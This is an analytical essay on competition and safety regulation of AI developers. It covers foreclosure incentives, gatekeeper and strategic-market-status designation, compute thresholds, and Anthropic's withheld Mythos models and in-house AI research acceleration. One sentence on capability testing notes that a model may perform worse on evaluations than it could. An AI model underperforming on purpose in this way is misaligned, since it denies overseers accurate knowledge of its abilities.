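The app companies' usual comparisons of one another's answers may not reveal the problem either, because seven of the ten will tend to agree. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes a similar effect among AI agents that shop for people. Early studies found that these agents concentrate their purchases on a few products, and that an update to the underlying model can shift those products' market shares substantially. Even models from different developers may share some faults, because they are trained on overlapping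 data with similar methods.

The damage depends on how an app uses its model. An app that filters the model's answers can limit a fault, and one with a tested backup can switch quickly. Azure's figures suggest that many companies would need time to switch, since most rely almost entirely on one model.

Shared dependence can also help, because a developer that corrects a closed model corrects it for all seven apps at once. Open models lack this advantage, because each company hosting one has to replace its own copy. If twenty companies hosted the same open model, the hosting market would look unconcentrated, but a flaw in the model would affect all twenty. Sales figures for the apps don't show which model each app runs on or which company can change it, so an official who wants to find these risks needs to ask about both.

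### When the supplier is also a rival

A developer that sells access to its model often competes with the companies that buy it. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells its own, Claude Code. Besanson built a mathematical model of when such a developer would gain by giving rivals worse service, such as slower answers or tighter limits on input length. Economists call this foreclosure, and a developer can do it without changing its price.

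The developer gains because some of the rivals' customers move to its own app. It loses because worse service leads some rivals to stop buying access. In Besanson's model, the developer gives its rivals worse service than its own app gets when

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · r · e / q.

On the left, α is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival app's market share. On the right, p is the price of API access, r is the chance that a rival uses the developer's model at all, and q is the quality of service that rivals receive. The last variable, e, measures how strongly r responds to that quality.

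Suppose α is 0.7, m is 0.5, S is 0.3 and s is 0.05. The left side is then about 0.079. The right side is about 0.063, using Besanson's standard values for the price (0.15), the chance (0.5) and the response (0.5), and an assumed service quality of 0.6. The left side is larger, so the developer favours its own app. If rivals could leave more easily and the response rose to 0.8, the right side would be 0.1 and the developer would do better to treat them well.

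In the model, cheaper API access reduces what the developer loses when a rival leaves, so a regulator who forced the price down could give the developer more reason to make the service worse. A price cap would therefore need some check on quality.

Besanson applied the model to four companies and found that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to favour their own products. Anthropic had little reason to favour its consumer chatbot, since about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and the API, but it had more reason to favour Claude Code. These results show incentives rather than conduct, and as of April 2026 Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic had given Claude Code preferential treatment. Many of the model's inputs are judgements, and it includes only one supplier. It accounts for competition from other developers only through how easily rivals can leave, the value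 that changed the answer in the example.

Besanson also considers developers that reserve their strongest models for selected partners. This exclusion raises separate problems because other customers can't compare service on a model they aren't allowed to buy.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, Varun Mohan, chief executive of the coding tool company Windsurf, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the direct access Windsurf bought to several Claude models, with less than five days' notice. Reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing power.

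Under Besanson's model, Anthropic may also have had another motive, because it had launched Claude Code the month before and Windsurf competed with it. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. After OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, the AI company Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access even though it still competed with Claude Code.

A price test would have missed the decision, because Anthropic did not raise the price of Claude and other customers could still buy it. Windsurf could get some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts, and it could promote Google's Gemini instead. These alternatives are good evidence that Anthropic did not have a monopoly over models for coding. The number of users who left Windsurf in those weeks would show more clearly how good the alternatives were, but nobody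 has published it.

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even when it refuses to supply a competitor, and the exceptions usually require monopoly power. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had about a third of enterprise API use, well short of monopoly power. Anthropic could still decide within a week to cut off the usual way one company's customers reached Claude.

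## Laws that name powerful firms without defining a market

A court could treat Anthropic's decision about Windsurf as an abuse of monopoly only if someone first defined a market and showed that Anthropic dominated it. Several newer laws don't require this. Under competition laws in the EU and Britain, officials name powerful companies in advance. AI safety laws in the EU, California and New York single out developers mostly by the computing power they used to train their models. None of these tests depends on a price, so all of them can cover a free chatbot, but they don't all cover the same companies.

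### How the EU names a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, browsers, messaging services, operating systems and virtual assistants.

A European Commission staff paper of April 2026 restates the criteria. The company must have had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the most recent one. In each of those three years, its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A company that meets the criteria must report itself. Once the Commission designates it, the company has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties, such as letting people change default settings easily.

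A company that passes these tests can still keep its service off the list by showing that it is not an important gateway. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 such rebuttals. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. Google and Microsoft kept Gmail and Outlook.com off the list because email runs on open standards, so a shop can write to a Gmail user without an agreement with Google. Microsoft's Bing, Apple's iMessage and Samsung's browser also stayed off, according to the European Commission. X, the social network that now shares an owner with xAI, stayed off after an investigation that ended in October 2024.

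The Commission can also designate a service that fails the numerical tests, as it did with the iPad's operating system in 2024, and it can reverse a designation. Its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) explains that the Commission dropped Facebook Marketplace because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services. The list includes Google and Meta for products such as Search, Android and WhatsApp, but not for Gemini or Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

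### A category with nobody in it

The DMA's list has included virtual assistants from the start, but Constantin reported that the Commission had never designated one as of September 2026. No company had told the Commission that its assistant met the numerical thresholds.

One obstacle is the DMA's definition of a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and in response gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Siri fits this definition when it plays a song. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports that some commentators think ChatGPT and Claude fall outside it, because their main purpose is to answer people directly. ICLE, a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, points out that a company which sells only AI escapes the DMA, however large it becomes, unless its product fits one of the listed services. The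 argument that ChatGPT falls outside the definition has weakened since OpenAI began letting other companies run their apps inside the chatbot, because somebody who books a hotel that way reaches another service through ChatGPT.

Those apps also affect the count of business users, because the DMA counts a virtual assistant's business users as the developers who make their software available through it. A travel company with an app inside ChatGPT would count, but an accounting firm that pays to use ChatGPT to draft letters would not.

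The Commission could instead treat ChatGPT as a search engine, as it already does under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and risks to the public, not with competition. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT for the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, mental well-being and elections.

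This designation covers only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159 million are people who use ChatGPT's search function, which is only a small part of its total use. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the law applies to ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not to its conversation. For example, a teenager who asks ChatGPT for advice about a friend may get an answer without any search.

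The DMA defines a search engine in almost the same words as the DSA, and counts the businesses whose websites appear in the index as business users. ChatGPT would easily have 10,000 of those, but it has not yet had enough end users for the three years the DMA requires. OpenAI reported only about 11 million EU search users for the six months to October 2024, too few for 2024 to count. The first three years that could all count are 2025 to 2027, so OpenAI would not have to report itself before 2028, more than five years after it launched ChatGPT.

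### What the Commission decided about AI in 2026

The Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026 and concluded it was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. Many of the companies and groups it consulted wanted stricter enforcement of the existing rules. Many others wanted a new category for AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that plainly included them. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, said competition in AI was strong and it was too early to intervene.

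The Commission answered that several duties already apply to AI through the services it has designated. Microsoft, for example, now lets people reassign the Copilot key on their keyboards to another AI service. The Commission promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, and whether to open the formal investigation required to add a new category. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, complained that the review made no concrete commitments on AI. It wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

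Some respondents had asked for a period shorter than three years because AI services change quickly. The Commission kept the three-year period and pointed to its power to designate a service that does not meet the numerical thresholds. It can also place lighter duties on a company that is clearly on its way to becoming a gatekeeper. This option seems well suited to ChatGPT, but the Commission has never used it.

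In June, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* that large technology companies were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants, and named Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that run them. In July, according to Hausfeld, the Commission set binding measures for Google that are meant to let rival assistants compete on equal terms on Android phones. It could do this without designating any assistant because Android was already designated.

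### Britain's strategic market status

A law that came into force in January 2025 lets Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity, such as search. Only companies with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide are eligible, and the CMA must also prove two things about them.

The company must have "substantial and entrenched" market power in the activity, judged over at least the next five years. It must also have a position of strategic significance, which requires at least one of these conditions: it is very large in the activity, many other firms rely on it, it can extend its power into other activities, or it strongly influences how other firms behave.

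The CMA doesn't have to define a relevant market. The experts who designed the regime thought that defining a market requires a "binary judgement" about which firms are inside it, and that this works poorly for digital products because they overlap and change. The CMA instead describes one of the company's activities and then looks at whatever limits the company's power in that activity, whether strongly or weakly.

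The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) was the first full use of the law. After nine months, the CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising together on 10 October 2025. Google had more than 90% of UK search queries and over 200,000 advertisers, while Bing's shares of queries and advertising were both below 5%. The CMA expected Google's power to last despite AI, partly because Google could build AI into its search engine and had the data and default placements that a rival would need.

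Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and brings no automatic duties. The CMA must consult on each rule and show that it is proportionate.

### Why AI Mode counts as search and Gemini doesn't

The CMA did not define a market, but it still had to decide which Google products belonged to general search. AI Overviews, the summaries above the results, and AI Mode, a tab for longer conversations, were easy to include because Google agreed that both were part of its search engine.

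The Gemini assistant was harder to classify because some people use it much as they use Google Search, but the CMA left it out of the designated activity. It reasoned that search results are only one of several inputs to Gemini's answers, that the evidence on how people use it was mixed, and that assistants were still a small and fast-changing field. The CMA said it would keep the decision under review. It can also sometimes make rules for a product outside the designated activity, for instance if Google used its power in search to favour that product unfairly.

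So the designation can cover a question typed into one Google text box but not the same question typed into another. Similarly, the CMA's designation covers the search tool that Google supplies to other websites when a website's owner sets it to search the whole web, but not when the owner limits it to particular sites.

The 90% share also depends on which queries the CMA counted. It included queries to ordinary search engines and AI queries for which the assistant used a search engine. If someone asks ChatGPT what causes hiccups and it answers from its training alone, the CMA doesn't count the question, even if the same person would have asked Google two years earlier. This understates how strongly assistants compete.

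The CMA's ranges allow a rough check of how much that matters. Five to ten Google searches a day for each of 68 million people come to about 10 to 20 billion a month. ChatGPT received one to two billion UK queries in June 2025. Even if every one of them had replaced a search, Google would still have at least about three quarters of the combined total. The CMA's conclusion was therefore safe in 2025, but it will become less safe if ChatGPT keeps growing during the five years the designation lasts.

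The CMA's view of assistants has already shifted. In June 2026 it imposed its first rules, which let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI search features, require fair ranking and help people move their data. On 23 September the CMA (2026) proposed that Android phones and the Chrome browser should offer people a choice of search service at first use and once a year after that. The options would include AI assistants that meet certain criteria. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that people increasingly use assistants "as their search service". A year earlier, the CMA had found a similar reason for including Gemini too weak.

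The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA published the responses on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). It was still analysing them in early November (Wraight, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, 2026) and expects to decide by the end of the year.

### Safety laws that count computing power

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

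The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, abilities and reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but this is only one criterion among several and doesn't decide the designation. The number of registered end users is another criterion, with no fixed threshold. The DMA also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but the accounting firm would count as one under Annex XIII and not under the DMA.

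California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same scope. The legislature first passed a version that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Later amendments replaced this test with California's revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with no sales could avoid the heaviest duties in both states.

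A rule of thumb gives the number of operations for a language model: six times the parameters it uses for each token, times the tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek published both figures for V3, its open-weight model of December 2024:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model, above the EU threshold but below the American one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish such figures for their leading models, but the best models passed 10²⁵ by 2023 and 10²⁶ by 2025, according to outside estimates.

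### Six developers under every test

In this table, "known" means an official decision or a company's own figures settle the point, "estimated" means indirect evidence supports it, and "unknown" means public evidence doesn't settle it.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA: company large enough | Yes (known) | Yes (known) | Yes (known) | Yes (known) | Yes (known, through its parent) | Unknown |
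| DMA: chatbot has enough users for three years | Not before 2028 if only search counts (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DMA: gatekeeper now | No (known) | Yes, but not for Gemini (known) | No (known) | Yes, but not for Meta AI (known) | No (known) | No (known) |
| DSA: chatbot has 45 million EU users | Yes (known) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
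| UK: turnover high enough | Unknown | Yes (known) | Unknown | Yes (known) | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK: strategic market status now | No (known) | Yes, but not for the Gemini assistant (known) | No (known) | No (known) | No (known) | No (known) |
| AI Act: over 10²⁵ operations | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Yes (known) | Yes (estimated) | Not V3 (estimated) |
| AI Act, Annex XIII: 10,000 EU business users | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
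| SB 53 and RAISE: over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Yes (estimated) | Revenue yes (known), operations unknown | Yes (estimated) | Not V3 (estimated) |

The competition laws currently apply to Google and Meta, but because of services other than chatbots. The safety laws probably apply to all five American developers in Europe and to at least four of them in California.

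The difference is clearest for Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses and may well have fewer than 45 million users in the EU. Having many business customers can't make up for a shortfall in users under the DMA, because a service has to pass both tests. Under Annex XIII, business customers alone are enough to show wide reach. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide, so it would pass if one in thirty was in the EU.

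Even Annex XIII does not fully measure Anthropic's reach. An insurer that uses Claude to assess claims is one business user, but a fault in Claude could affect a million policyholders who have never opened the chatbot and wouldn't appear in any of these counts.

xAI looks small or large depending on the law. The Commission decided that X was not an important route by which businesses reach their customers, so the group escaped the DMA. But xAI trains some of the largest models, and the number of shops that advertise on X has no bearing on how dangerous one of those models could be.

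DeepSeek is the hardest to classify. Anybody can download its weights and run them without registering with DeepSeek, so a count of registered users would miss much of their use. Low training compute doesn't prove that a model is weak either, since V3 competed with models that probably took several times as much. If officials designated a model like V3, its developer could do little about copies already in circulation. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) makes the same point about open models in general, which others can modify for harmful purposes after release.

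Google and Meta are gatekeepers under the DMA because of products that long predate their chatbots. Two of those products, Android and WhatsApp, give the companies control of channels for distributing chatbots. The DMA is well suited to regulating this kind of control, but it does little about a developer that has no channel of its own and still decides alone what its model will do.

### Are thresholds quick and certain?

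Speed is the main argument for designation. According to Bruegel, much of the case for the DMA was that it would let officials act early, because ordinary competition cases had proved too slow to keep up with the large platforms. The Commission named its first six gatekeepers four months after the DMA began to apply, while the US Department of Justice waited almost four years after suing Google for a finding that it had a search monopoly.

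Under the DMA, duties follow automatically once a company is named, but in Britain the CMA has to impose them separately. It imposed its first rule on Google nearly seventeen months after opening the investigation, and the choice screens are still pending. Tailoring rules to one company causes this delay, though the process is still fast compared with a monopoly trial.

The second advantage is certainty. A company can compare its user numbers with the DMA's thresholds and know whether it has to report itself. But meeting them often doesn't settle whether a company is designated. Of the 15 rebuttals, the Commission rejected only three outright. In the other twelve, it either agreed with the company or thought the matter needed a closer look. Gatekeepers accepted most designations without contesting them, but a chatbot company near the thresholds would surely contest its own.

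Any threshold will also be arbitrary for models near it. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations is no safer than one trained with 10²⁵. Some gatekeepers make the same complaint about the DMA, and suggest that lawmakers chose its thresholds to catch companies from certain countries. The Commission replies that the gatekeepers also include Booking.com, which is Dutch, and ByteDance, which is Chinese. It adds that mistakes can be corrected in both directions, because companies that meet the thresholds can rebut the presumption that they are gatekeepers, and the Commission can designate companies that don't meet them. This is a fair answer as long as officials use both procedures. The Commission has often accepted rebuttals, but has rarely designated a service that fell below the thresholds.

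### Measures that go out of date

Computing power becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. About two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with 10²⁵, and the new model would not count as a frontier model in California. A threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more developers will train models above 10²⁵ that are ordinary for their time and cause little concern, but the EU will still supervise them.

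Lawmakers expected this, so the Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. But an update needs a better measure. Tests of what a model can do would be more direct, but developers run many of those tests themselves, and a model may do worse on them than it could. Counting operations has an advantage for a law meant to apply before anything goes wrong, because a developer knows roughly how many a training run will take before it starts.

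User counts accurately measure past use, which is why the DMA requires three years of them. A three-year record makes sense as a test of market power, which by definition has to last. It is much less suitable for safety, because a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day a developer puts it into an existing chatbot.

### Is a large company a powerful one?

Economists' strongest complaint is that these laws treat size as proof of market power. Gmail has an enormous number of users, yet the Commission decided it was not a gateway. The British government accepted the point when it designed its own law, writing that size "does not in itself indicate a competition problem". The CMA therefore has to prove market power separately, which takes a nine-month investigation and a good deal of judgement.

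The complaint has some force for chatbots, because a user count doesn't measure how easily people can leave. ChatGPT could have 159 million search users in the EU and still lose many of them within months if it got worse, since trying another chatbot takes a minute.

But the number of users matters for safety even when everyone can leave. If ChatGPT began to give dangerous medical advice, the number of people at risk on the first day would depend on how many use it, not on how many would switch once they found out. The DSA uses its threshold of 45 million users to judge how far a fault could spread, which is a reasonable use of it, although the threshold is a poor test of market power.

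Training thresholds track power over deployment more closely, because the company that trains a closed model usually decides who gets it. They also apply before a model has any users, but they put duties only on the developer. A phone maker that chooses which assistant answers spoken questions, or a supplier that rations the developer's computing power, may never have trained a model using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations.

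## Models kept from general release: control with no sale to measure

Under computing thresholds, the developer still decides whether its model will have any users. Anthropic made that decision several times in 2026. In April it gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had picked, and in November its chief executive disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Both decisions determined who could use some of the most capable AI in existence, but the usual tests of market power would capture hardly any of this control.

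### Who got Mythos

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose programming skill also made it very good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic provided access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing such flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

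In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic consulted its existing partners, the security industry and the US government, but chose the organisations itself.

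Anthropic said it stopped there because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need the most advanced security tools. By June, about 200 organisations had Mythos, at most roughly one for every thousand expected to need such tools.

The programme has since become more open, and security teams and life scientists can now apply for the current version, Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor safety. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general use, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of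 scientific research and Mythos 75.3%, so most customers would hardly notice the difference. Anthropic's restriction now applies to using the model without some of its safeguards.

The US government can also control deployment, and for some weeks in 2026 it had more power over the deployment of Mythos 5 than Anthropic did. On 12 June Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, with the government's approval.

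Other developers have held models back. OpenAI has its own programme for vetted security professionals, and Anthropic's benchmark comparisons include a specialised OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. Google described its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer the public a general-purpose chatbot based on it until it released Bard in March 2023.

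### The pause in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed the pause in an essay on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause pushed back some launches and will last until Anthropic itself judges that the classifiers have improved. The company had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also delayed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

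In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of rules he wants in law. He believes responsible companies attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors would have stopped Anthropic from withholding a product.

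### What a model does before anyone can buy it

A developer can also get a great deal of value from a model without selling it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude carried out most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

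IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. The ratings need an outside check because a Claude model produced them, but the rise since February is too large to dismiss easily.

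METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a partial check by spending eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), rests partly on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

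METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Benchmarks also may not reflect messier work.

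Even a doubling of the pace of progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that boost in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total pace, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods varies with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. The estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how much experiments matter.

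Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. The company wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones.

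### Running the tests on a withheld model

Mythos 5.2 has a price, so an official could begin the standard test by supposing that it rose from $8 to $8.40 per million input tokens. But Anthropic's vetting limits the number of buyers more than the price does. Suppose 200 organisations have access, another 1,000 have applied, and 30 customers leave because of the rise. Anthropic could admit 30 similar applicants and sell as much as before. The rise would be profitable despite Anthropic losing 15% of its original customers, about twice the critical loss at a 60% margin. The official would conclude that Mythos is a market of its own, but only because Anthropic had been turning buyers away.

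A model that only Anthropic's staff use has no price. A competition official could instead imagine its quality falling by 10%, but outsiders wouldn't experience any change, and they can't compare the model with a competitor's because they've never used it. Anthropic's researchers would notice, but they don't choose between suppliers as customers do.

The next step is to see where users go, but people can't switch away from a model they don't have. The June suspension offers a way round this for Fable 5 because it removed the model from every customer at once. A reseller's records could show which models those customers used instead, much as outages did in the Meta case. This would identify substitutes for Fable in ordinary work but reveal little about the security work that Fable's safeguards block. To learn about that work, an official could ask the organisations that Anthropic rejected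 whether they had found another model, made do with Fable or given up.

Market shares also leave out in-house use. Suppose two developers each sell $10 billion of access a year, and one of them also has a private model that does the work of 10,000 researchers. Each has 50% of sales. Under the 1982 US guidelines, the private model would add almost nothing to its owner's share, because no owner would give up the work of 10,000 researchers to sell access at a 5% higher price.

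### Could a court order a release?

Competition law has rules for companies that refuse to sell. In the United States the leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), about a telephone company that had given competitors poor access to its network. The Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. It distinguished a 1985 case in which the owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. Ending a presumably profitable arrangement suggested that the ski company was giving up money to damage a competitor. The Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability.

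A company suing for access to Mythos would first have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. Anthropic has about a third of enterprise API use, which wouldn't be enough unless the court accepted a much narrower market, perhaps one for models with Mythos's security skills. The plaintiff would then have to identify what Anthropic had stopped doing. Anthropic never sold Mythos to the general public, so a rejected applicant hasn't lost anything it used to have. A competitor might reply that many others buy the model at a published price, which brings the case closer to Aspen.

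Giving up profit counted against the ski company, but it would be hard to interpret here. Amodei openly calls the delays costly. A developer that gives up profit to prevent cyberattacks may have the same financial accounts as one that does so to weaken a competitor, so a judge would have to rely on internal documents and on how the developer chose its customers.

European law starts from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper publisher was refused access to a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice set three conditions for treating such a refusal as an abuse of dominance. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, it must lack an objective justification, and the service must be indispensable. To prove indispensability, the publisher had to show that a second delivery network would be unviable even for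 a newspaper as large as its competitor's, not just uneconomic for one with a small circulation.

By that standard, a start-up that can't afford to train a model like Mythos would lose if a company of Anthropic's size could afford to. OpenAI and Google can train frontier models. The start-up's best argument would be that an alternative arriving in a year may be useless to a company that needs one now.

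The Court relaxed these conditions in February 2025. Italy's competition authority had fined Google about €102 million for refusing to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's display, work with an app for finding and booking charging points. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has developed a platform intending to let others use it. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

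Anthropic sells Mythos through its API and always planned for outsiders to use it, so if Anthropic were dominant, it might well fall under the newer rule. A model that never leaves the company would fall under *Bronner*. The security exception fits Anthropic's stated reason fairly well, but the Court was concerned with harm to the platform, while Anthropic fears that customers might harm other people's computers.

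Both systems are therefore easier on a developer that keeps a model entirely to itself than on one that gives some customers access. A cautious lawyer might recommend complete secrecy, even though a restricted release lets outsiders repair their software and learn what the model can do. The rules can also sometimes force a company to supply more people, but they can't force it to withhold a model that is too dangerous to release.

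### A product in development

Under the European Commission's guidance on market definition, officials can also assign a product still in development to the market where it will compete. This works for a drug in clinical trials because the drug has a target disease and each stage of testing brings it closer to sale.

Officials could treat one of Anthropic's paused models in the same way. Anthropic has said it intends to resume releases, and the model will probably compete with the chatbots and API models already on sale. Because it would have no sales, officials couldn't give it a market share, though they could consider it as future competition. A model built only to speed up its developer's own research may never become a product that officials could place in a market.

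For research at an earlier stage, the guidance lets officials identify the area in which companies compete to innovate, and it accepts measures other than sales, such as research spending. This suits frontier AI better. An official could compare how much computing power developers use for research, including the power that runs their in-house models. Anthropic published some figures on its own computing use in September. Unlike METR, the Commission can demand confidential records and fine a company that withholds them. But a developer's share of research spending is only a rough guide to capability, since better methods may achieve more with less spending.

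### Months until somebody else has it

A more direct measure of how long a developer's decision to withhold a model matters is the time between that developer having a capability and another developer offering it to the people who were denied access. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept back the largest version. Its exclusive control lasted about six months, until two recent computer science graduates released their own copy in August. OpenAI released the original in November.

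How long customers wait for Mythos's abilities depends on the use. By 12 June, just over two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, customers had Fable 5, with much of the same general ability. The wait has been much longer for the security work that Fable's safeguards block. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the April announcement.

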